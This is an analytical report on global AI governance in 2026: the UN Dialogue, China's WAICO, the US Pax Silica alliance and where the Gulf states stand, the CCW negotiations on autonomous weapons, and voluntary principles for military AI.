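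Some observers had hoped for more from the Dialogue. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested that it aim for a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" and warned that its credibility depended on getting the first meeting right. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) called it a rare opportunity as other routes to cooperation narrow. Both views are reasonable. Most of the 118 countries that belonged to none of the earlier initiatives had no other meeting at which to raise these questions, but they will lose interest if the next Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, produces only another summary.

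Ali Al Shidhani, Oman's undersecretary for communications, said in Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) that Oman used the Geneva meeting to present its vision of an inclusive global framework that supports innovation and serves all countries. Hardly any delegation would oppose these aims. In Geneva that week, Saudi Arabia's AI authority also helped present DCO's guidebook for turning ethical principles into policy.

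The UAE's best-known contribution was to a separate event with a similar name, the "AI Governance Dialogue" of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology. The head of the UAE's telecommunications regulator co-chaired it in July 2025, a year before the General Assembly's Dialogue first met. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises the discussion.

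### A framework within a year

Guterres called for firmer measures at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop a risk framework within a year, backed by credible and independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Reporting a near miss can warn other countries that the same system might cause harm if they use it.

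The UN Secretary-General suggested that states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), published in The Express Tribune. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

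The two depend on each other. Suppose governments agree that nobody may release a model that enables more than 30 out of 100 novices to complete a difficult laboratory task. One country's testers give the novices a day and a basic chatbot, and 12 succeed. Another country's testers give them two weeks and a version of the same model that can search the scientific literature, and 41 succeed. The second country will block the model and the first will not, although both applied the agreed limit. The limit means little until governments also agree how to run the test, and a developer would have good reason to prefer the country whose test is easier to pass.

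Independent oversight is harder still, because the United States and China would have to let outsiders examine models before release, and both regard these systems as strategic assets. Neither Xinhua nor The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported a response to the proposal from either government, but their earlier conduct gives some indication. The United States voted against the Panel's membership, and its delegate in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI altogether. In September President Trump had company executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. China usually supports a central role for the UN and would find the general idea easier to endorse, but it is unclear whether it would open its laboratories to inspectors.

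Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The Panel and the Dialogue can provide evidence and hold meetings, but states would need a new mandate to negotiate limits or create an inspectorate. Guterres also asked the Security Council for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for human control of nuclear decisions. Those proposals need separate talks because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue covers military systems.

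The Barbados summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was mostly about investment in poorer countries, for many of which the price of chips is a more immediate problem than the behaviour of frontier models. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropists pay for regional pools of processors, so that every country has access to a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, Barbados's prime minister, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

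### The organisation in Shanghai

China offers help with that problem through a new body. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting closed, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a Shanghai-based organisation whose official English name is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Omani media called it the "Global AI Cooperation Organisation". Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, and reports that Guterres attended the ceremony.

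*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which makes it more formal than the declarations from Bletchley to Paris. But a treaty that creates an organisation mainly settles who belongs to it and how it works, and need not restrict what members do with AI. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its general aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI.

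*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists three main functions for the new organisation: harmonising technical standards, making systems compatible with each other and supporting open-source software. The list includes no power to inspect a model, ban a use or penalise a member.

Standards can still affect which suppliers win government contracts. If WAICO agreed on a format for connecting AI systems to government databases, Omani ministries might require it in their contracts. Chinese suppliers that had helped design the format would be ready immediately, while an American supplier would have to adapt its product or lose the sale. Members would also benefit, because a ministry could change suppliers without rebuilding its databases. The host's influence will depend largely on how WAICO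 makes decisions and who funds it, since a host that provides most of the staff and money can shape the agenda without a veto.

President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His government can cite the UN Charter language and Guterres's presence as evidence that WAICO will support the UN. A sceptic could reply that a permanent organisation with its own standards work will divert attention from a Dialogue that meets for two days a year. Both could be right, for instance if WAICO's members arrived at the next Dialogue with a common position.

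Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brings the total to 37. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members, so at least one other country has probably signed with less publicity.

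China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of its National People's Congress approved it on 6 November in a single sentence, without mentioning when it would take effect. Treaties of this kind usually need a set number of ratifications to take effect. Three days later, Guo was still describing the organisation as in preparation and invited more countries to join. Oman has signed the agreement, but will be fully bound only once it has ratified it by royal decree and the agreement is in force.

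### Why Oman signed

Al Shidhani expected membership to strengthen Oman's ability to develop and use AI, give it access to other members' expertise and to advanced research, and let it help shape international rules. These aims are consistent with Oman's UNESCO assessment, which treated dependence on foreign cloud companies as a strategic risk. A country that can download an open model and run it on its own computers depends less on a foreign company's prices and terms, and Chinese developers publish most of the best open models.

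Oman is the only GCC state known to have signed. One founding member is still unidentified, so it is too early to conclude that the other five refused, and none of them has publicly explained a decision to stay out. Iran's membership is one plausible obstacle. Times of Oman reported that Qatar and Bahrain were intercepting Iranian attacks in the week of the Shanghai ceremony. Iran signed two weeks later. But the Gulf states belong to many organisations with Iran, including the UN, and Iran's later signature can't explain why a state stayed away on 16 July. Access to American chips is probably a stronger reason, at least for the states with the largest data centre plans.

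### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. It covers computing power, semiconductors, critical minerals and energy, according to Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026). Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement* (2026) describes it as a crucial part of Washington's strategy to push allies to stop working with rivals such as China.

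Qatar signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 January 2026, according to The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026). The UAE signed two days later in Abu Dhabi, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* counts the UAE as the ninth signatory, after Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

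Reports that Pax Silica has a much larger membership confuse two documents. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, 35 countries signed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunities. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) treats all 35 as members and calls Pax Silica a treaty. But MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact* reports that Bahrain signed the statement without having been admitted to the alliance, so not every signatory is a member. States have also joined Pax Silica with only a minister's signature, which suggests that it is a political declaration rather than a treaty.

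Signatories of the June statement promised "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research and cooperation on trusted chip supplies. They also agreed to explore exporting AI technology together.

The UAE has proposed an "assurance platform" that would give verifiable information on where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The plan for checking compliance is more concrete than anything in the Paris Call or the WAICO functions that RCC lists. It would protect American export controls, and the same information could one day help inspectors find out who is training a very large model.

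Saudi Arabia had not joined Pax Silica when the UAE did. According to Gulf News' *Major move*, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said he had held a first round of talks in Riyadh, but noted that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had a substantial AI deal. A state with enough money and direct access to the US government may not need the group.

### Are the Gulf states keeping ties with both sides?

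The memberships only partly support the view, common among commentators, that the Gulf states are balancing between the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggests that balancing is becoming harder.

| GCC state | US-led arrangements | Shanghai organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Signed the June 2026 statement; not then a Pax Silica member | No known signature |
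| Kuwait | No known signature | No known signature |
| Oman | No known signature | Founding signatory |
| Qatar | Pax Silica member; signed the June statement | No known signature |
| Saudi Arabia | Bilateral AI deal; outside Pax Silica in January 2026 | No known signature |
| UAE | Pax Silica member; signed the June statement | No known signature |

The six states include members of both camps, but none is known to belong to both. The UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, Almheiri (2026), wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the country "is all in on the United States" on AI. Strong wording is to be expected from an attaché whose job is to promote trade with America, but the Emirati company G42 had already sold its Chinese investments under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

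However, memberships leave out much of what happens in practice. The UAE also belongs to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, whose leaders issued a joint statement on AI governance in July 2025. Two months later, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open models. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, said in 2025 that it was running the Chinese model DeepSeek in its own data centre. The claim of ties with both sides is fairly accurate for software and diplomacy but much less so for advanced chips, where American export controls leave the largest buyers little choice.

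Oman's position is easier for now because its computing plans are small, but the supercomputer centre proposed in its UNESCO report could change that. If Oman bought American processors for the centre and ran Chinese models on them, the US government might ask who else could use the machines, and WAICO membership would give it an obvious reason to ask.

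## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. These talks are separate from the UN's new Panel and Dialogue. On 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of experts two years to write an international instrument on these weapons, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

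The Science Diplomat (2026) headlined its report *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, while the legal news service JURIST chose *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both headlines are fair. The experts previously had to list what an instrument might contain, and now they have to write it. But they work by consensus, so any party can still block a binding text in 2028.

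### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols, each on one type of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of a ban that came before the weapon was used, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. The parties adopted their most recent protocol, on unexploded and abandoned munitions, in 2003.

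In 2013 the parties called a first informal meeting on autonomous weapons. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which they have reconvened every year since. Its mandates grew slowly. In 2021 the parties asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty, a set of guidelines or some other agreed text.

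The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. It met formally for 30 days in that period and, from the second session of 2024, worked on a draft he had written. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Officially, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

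Agreement required concessions. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows Austria complaining a week later that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the text no longer mentioned the need for autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for their use to be traceable. In den Bosch called the report a "monumental result", with some reason, since the United States, Russia and China had all accepted a common description of an autonomous weapon, which the group had sought for years.

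### The two-tier approach

Most supporters of a treaty want rules in two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The second would regulate the rest by limiting what they may attack, where and for how long, and by requiring human control.

Both tiers build on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't make either judgement. The draft of July 2026 therefore prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop this law, supported that paragraph of the draft in a working paper, ICRC (2026).

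Brazil said the final report fell short of recognising that prohibition. Delegations disagree on whether the first tier survived. France found "clear prohibitions" in the report, while Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect the two-tier approach. They probably disagree because the surviving prohibitions mostly repeat general law. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), which summarised the official documents, the ICRC told the November conference that the experts had failed to agree on specific prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles.

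In the second tier, states should also operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. States should set appropriate limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much.

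The wording on human control is a compromise. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes the United States' earlier argument that "human control" was a new term that the law did not require and that states understood differently. The July draft used "human judgement and control", and the final report uses "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon.

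### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts people

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, and cause loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. This description excludes attacks in which the people in charge choose the specific target and the time.

Suppose a frigate in the Gulf has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. When the ship's radar detects an attack, the crew switches the gun to automatic. The crew has chosen a class of target, but the gun identifies which objects belong to it. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that a weapon can still fit the text's description when people choose the class of target in this way. The chair also explains that a weapon's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. This gun is meant for missiles, which have nobody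 on board, but it could also bring down an aircraft with a crew. It is therefore probably an autonomous weapon under the text.

The gun would meet the report's limits fairly easily. It fires only at fast, low objects that approach the ship within two kilometres. It stays in automatic mode for the 20 minutes of the attack, and an officer can switch it off at any time. The main danger is that the sensors will mistake an aircraft for a missile. People make such mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner over the Gulf for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

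The drone is a much harder case. An operator sends it to circle over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for three hours and attack anyone carrying a rifle. The drone selects whom to attack and when, so the description clearly covers it, but the text does not ban it. The text only calls for "appropriate" limits, with no figures. In three hours, a farmer with a hunting rifle or a police officer could walk into the area. A soldier could also be wounded or try to surrender, and the law protects soldiers in either situation. If the drone can recognise a rifle but not raised hands, using it this way would almost certainly be unlawful under the existing rules.

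The operator could tighten the limits to one trench and ten minutes, and watch the video, ready to abort. A lawyer might then approve the attack. If the operator also picked out a particular squad in the trench and decided when to strike, the attack would seem to fall outside the description. The same drone can thus be covered in one attack but not in another, even though the description is supposed to depend on what a weapon can do.

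The ICRC instead wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would prohibit the drone over the trench as well as the one over the wider area. The frigate's gun would remain legal, subject to restrictions.

Modern weapons are also often networked, which makes the description harder to apply. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The final text covers components "operating together", which could include even a distant sensor that might help find a target. On this reading, a Kuwaiti radar sending data to an automatic battery in Saudi Arabia might count as part of the weapon, and could need the legal review that many states must carry out for new weapons. Sari doubts that this broad reading was necessarily intended.

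### How one government can hold up the rest

The parties had a wide choice of mandates when they met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The United States had proposed a slow process towards a voluntary text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had suggested a compromise between the two (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

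| Mandate | Type of text | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The CCW works by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference ended without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure. Russia had used a similar tactic in November 2024, when a dispute over the rules of procedure took up much of one day of a three-day meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

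A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail. On Friday the draft mandate changed from a "framework protocol" to a protocol, and then to an instrument with the "presumption" of a protocol. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer called for a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

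Løvold favours a treaty. The meeting was held in private, so his account of who objected to what depends partly on what delegates told him. The adopted decision matches his description of the result and doesn't contain the word "negotiate".

The expert group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. Its report has to recommend whether they should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, and that recommendation also needs consensus. A government that prefers guidelines therefore has little reason to compromise, because there will be no protocol if the group can't agree.

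Consensus has serious defenders, including some who want binding rules. Singapore told the preparatory meeting in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. India and South Korea warned that rival sets of rules could emerge if the talks moved elsewhere. These are good reasons to try for consensus, but weaker reasons to keep trying indefinitely while armies deploy the weapons.

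### The General Assembly route

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 with 164 votes in favour. In December 2024 the full Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to AlgeriaTech. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) explains that these informal talks in 2025 were also open to nongovernmental organisations. They gave states outside the CCW a place to speak. A third resolution won 156 votes in committee in November 2025.

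The latest committee vote, on 29 October 2026, was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States and Israel joined the three states that had voted against in 2024. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations", but they declined to do so in Geneva three weeks later.

The Assembly could go further and start negotiations itself. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the Assembly adopted the text within a week by 154 votes to 3. It also convened the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Singapore fears the same outcome for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

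States can also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Supporters argue that such treaties make a weapon harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, even for states that haven't joined. This may work less well for autonomous weapons. An investigator can photograph a mine or the remains of a cluster bomb, but a drone that selected its own target may look exactly like one under remote control.

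The pro-treaty states haven't yet committed to either course. Løvold concludes that they now have to look outside the CCW. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, advised against leaving it. Brazil called the CCW the best path but warned that the goal could not wait forever.

### The case for binding rules and the case against

The US government's case for a voluntary text is mainly practical. In its working paper of 4 November, it argued that states can revise such a text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. As with the Gulf's ethics texts, the speed of change is a good reason to keep technical detail out of binding law, but the rules that supporters of binding law most want are not technical. A ban on weapons with unpredictable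 effects would not need revision when sensors improved, and states could leave testing methods to guidelines. A government can also abandon a voluntary rule during a war, when civilians most need it.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate told the September meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI and that human control is important, but that each state should choose the form of that control. An army that sends out an indiscriminate drone does already break the law. Austria replies that separate national interpretations will undermine that law. One army might consider its control adequate if a weapon operates for three hours over a hundred square kilometres, while another might allow ten minutes over a trench, and there would be no common standard for judging either.

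China is between the camps. It abstained in October, but told the September meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the others, which resembles the two-tier approach. The best argument for its proposal is that a narrow ban might attract the major powers. But to count as unacceptable, a weapon would have to be lethal, indiscriminate, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once activated and able to change its own behaviour by learning. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so the ban would have very little effect.

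The seven states that proposed a one-year deadline argued that the experts had identified the open questions and should settle them in negotiations instead of repeating the debate. New Zealand added that a treaty would set common obligations and improve compliance with the law. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows wide support for a treaty, although JURIST notes that the campaign's count includes states that are merely open to negotiating one. The main objection is still Singapore's, but supporters can answer that a treaty among 98 states would at least bind those 98, many of which buy weapons from the states that oppose it.

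The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict all others. After the conference it argued that AI had already been shown to act beyond the control of its developers and users. Its president and Guterres had jointly renewed their appeal for a treaty in August, saying that "the risks have intensified", according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The ICRC's case is strongest for unpredictable weapons, since no army can claim to obey the law with a weapon whose effects it can't foresee. The proposed ban on weapons that target people is more contested. A military lawyer could object that a machine might one day identify fighters more accurately than a frightened soldier does, and that a ban would then lead to more deaths. But the ICRC objects to letting a machine decide to kill a person partly on ethical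 grounds, which would still apply if the machine were more accurate.

### Regional communiqués

Groups of states in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have adopted common positions outside the UN. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration with the same aim in Trinidad and Tobago that September. West African states followed with the Freetown Communiqué in Sierra Leone in April 2024.

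All three are political texts that support the same goal and create no legal duties, but they helped their members in different ways. Several Caribbean states are not parties to the CCW, so a regional declaration was one of the few ways they could influence the debate. In Latin America, the communiqué united a region that already had leading treaty supporters, including Brazil and Chile, which had joined Austria in proposing negotiations in 2018.

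The communiqués probably helped supporters build a large majority in New York. The first General Assembly resolution came nine months after the Belén meeting, and three of the seven states behind the 2026 proposal for a protocol are Latin American. But it is difficult to show that the communiqués changed any government's vote. Mali and Niger voted against the 2023 resolution and were no longer among the opponents in December 2024, after the Freetown meeting. By then, however, both had announced that they were leaving the West African bloc, ECOWAS. In Geneva, Russia and the United States got a weaker mandate despite the communiqués.

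There is no known Arab or Gulf equivalent. The Arab Charter on AI ethics calls for people to be able to stop autonomous machines, but it takes no position on a weapons treaty. Egypt was the most active Arab government in these talks in 2026. It was the only Arab state to submit a working paper to the expert group that year, according to a list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). In October, it called for negotiations within a fixed period.

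### Where the Gulf states stand

There are fewer records of the six GCC states' positions. Their clearest collective position comes through the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries to which all six belong. At the November conference, the movement's members called for urgent work on a binding instrument under the CCW. It is unclear whether the Arab Group, the Arab states' bloc at the UN, took its own position on the new mandate.

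| GCC state | Joined the CCW | First Committee vote, November 2023 | First Committee vote, October 2026 | Collective statement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 2016 | Did not oppose or abstain | Not against | Non-Aligned call for a binding text |
| Kuwait | 2013 | Did not oppose or abstain | Not against | Non-Aligned call for a binding text |
| Oman | No known accession | Did not oppose or abstain | Not against | Unclear, as a state outside the CCW |
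| Qatar | 2009 | Did not oppose or abstain | Not against | Non-Aligned call for a binding text |
| Saudi Arabia | 2007 | Abstained | Not against | Non-Aligned call for a binding text |
| UAE | 2009 | Abstained | Not against | Non-Aligned call for a binding text |

"Not against" could mean a vote in favour, an abstention or an absence. The published reports of the October 2026 vote name all five opponents, but only one of the nine countries that abstained, China.

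Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained in 2023, which is a reason not to treat the Non-Aligned paper as strong evidence of each member's views. The bloc has about 120 members and speaks in general terms, and a member with doubts can let the text pass and vote differently in New York. Both countries are also building arms industries that make drones, which may be one reason for their caution.

The two-tier approach would suit the Gulf states. They need air defences that can fire automatically when missiles are minutes away, which the second tier would allow within limits. They have much less need for drones that target people, and good reason to fear their use by Iran or armed groups in Yemen and Iraq. In a communiqué, the Gulf states could support a ban on such drones and ask for clear rules on missile defence, which other regions have had less reason to address in their texts. Heads of state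 could approve the communiqué at a summit without creating a legal duty.

It would have some influence in Geneva, where five of the six Gulf states can help shape the instrument or block it. Oman can attend as an observer, but it has no part in the consensus unless it joins the CCW.

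## Voluntary rules for responsible military AI

Armed forces use a lot of AI that isn't a weapon, including software that sorts intercepted messages, plans operations, predicts engine failures and works out which unit should get fuel first. The CCW's experts discuss weapons that select and attack targets, so most of this software falls outside their work. Since 2023, governments have covered the wider field in voluntary political declarations, namely the outcome texts of a series of summits and a separate declaration that the United States initiated. The UN General Assembly took up the subject in 2024, but its resolutions aren't binding either.

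### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and include companies and researchers. The hosts invited every state except Russia, which they excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Each summit produced a text that governments could endorse.

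| Summit | Outcome text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 58 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The first two totals come from HCSS, a Dutch think tank that serves as secretariat to the summits' expert commission. More than 90 countries sent delegations to Seoul, so about two-thirds of them backed the text. In A Coruña, less than half of the countries attending signed. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports 35 of 85, while Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts attendance at 80.

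Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute the drop mainly to geopolitics, because governments that are no longer sure of their relations with Washington are reluctant to sign principles it might oppose. Dawn reported that some governments were uncomfortable with the text even though it was non-binding. The drop is also smaller than it first appeared. Ten more states had joined by July, so the fairer comparison is between 45 and 63. But late signatures don't explain why the two leading AI powers stayed out, and both had also sent much smaller delegations than they sent to Seoul.

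No GCC state is among the 45 countries listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Morocco is the only Arab country on the list, which also includes Pakistan and Türkiye. It is less certain which of the six GCC states backed the two earlier texts.

The texts became more practical over time. The Call to Action was mostly a statement of principle. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) invites governments to write testing requirements into their purchasing rules, keep audit trails, report incidents and appoint an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It does not address nuclear weapons, although the Seoul Blueprint had called for human control over decisions to use them.

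A few of its recommendations address destabilising uses. States could explain their policies to each other, hold joint tabletop exercises and consider "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of escalation. If one navy's surveillance software mistook a neighbour's fishing vessels for missile boats leaving port, a direct line between the two headquarters could correct the error in minutes. Both neighbours would have to agree to such a line, however, and neither Iran nor any Gulf Arab state has endorsed the text.

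### The Political Declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. According to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, these states recognise that people interpret "artificial intelligence" in different ways, but they settled on a broad meaning that includes planning and logistics software as well as weapons.

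The Declaration has ten measures. The most important ones require armed forces to:

- take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they use AI lawfully
- have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons
- define what each system is for, and use methods and data that their own staff can audit
- test systems rigorously for those uses, throughout the time they are in service
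- train the people who use or approve them, including about automation bias
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off a system that shows it

Other rules cover unintended bias and the care staff should take. The text uses the word "appropriate" throughout, so each government decides how much oversight or testing is enough.

Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, is the only GCC state known to have endorsed the Declaration. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed the text by March 2024, when the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first plenary meeting. It also reports that the endorsing states planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

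Just Security reported in July 2026 that the United States had suspended its efforts to promote the Declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. Endorsing governments can still follow the ten measures, but they will get less help without American money and staff. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits could take over some of the Declaration's training and advisory work.

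### A targeting system from purchase to use

A hypothetical defence ministry has endorsed both the Declaration and the Pathways. It buys software that searches drone video, satellite images and radio traffic for hidden missile launchers and proposes them as targets. The software is a decision-support system because an officer decides whether to strike.

| Stage | Measure | Compliance on paper | Compliance in practice |
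|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Defined use, auditable methods | The contract describes the use as "operational planning" and includes a summary of the training data | The contract names launchers as the only targets and lets the ministry's experts inspect the data |
| Before deployment | Legal review | A lawyer reads the rule that an officer must approve each strike | The lawyer also asks how long the officer will have and how often the software is wrong |
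| Before deployment | Senior oversight | A general approves the system once, after a short briefing | The general must approve it again after every major update |
| Before use | Training | Officers attend a lecture on automation bias | Officers practise on cases that include planted mistakes |
| During use | Ability to disengage | The system has an off switch | The commander knows when to use it and has staff who can take over |

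The purchase affects every later stage. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* warns states against becoming dependent on the supplier when they import software, and offers five governance questions to ask before signing. If only the foreign supplier can inspect or repair the system, the ministry will need that supplier's help to audit it during a war. The Gulf states buy most of their advanced weapons abroad, so the purchase is probably their best chance to impose conditions.

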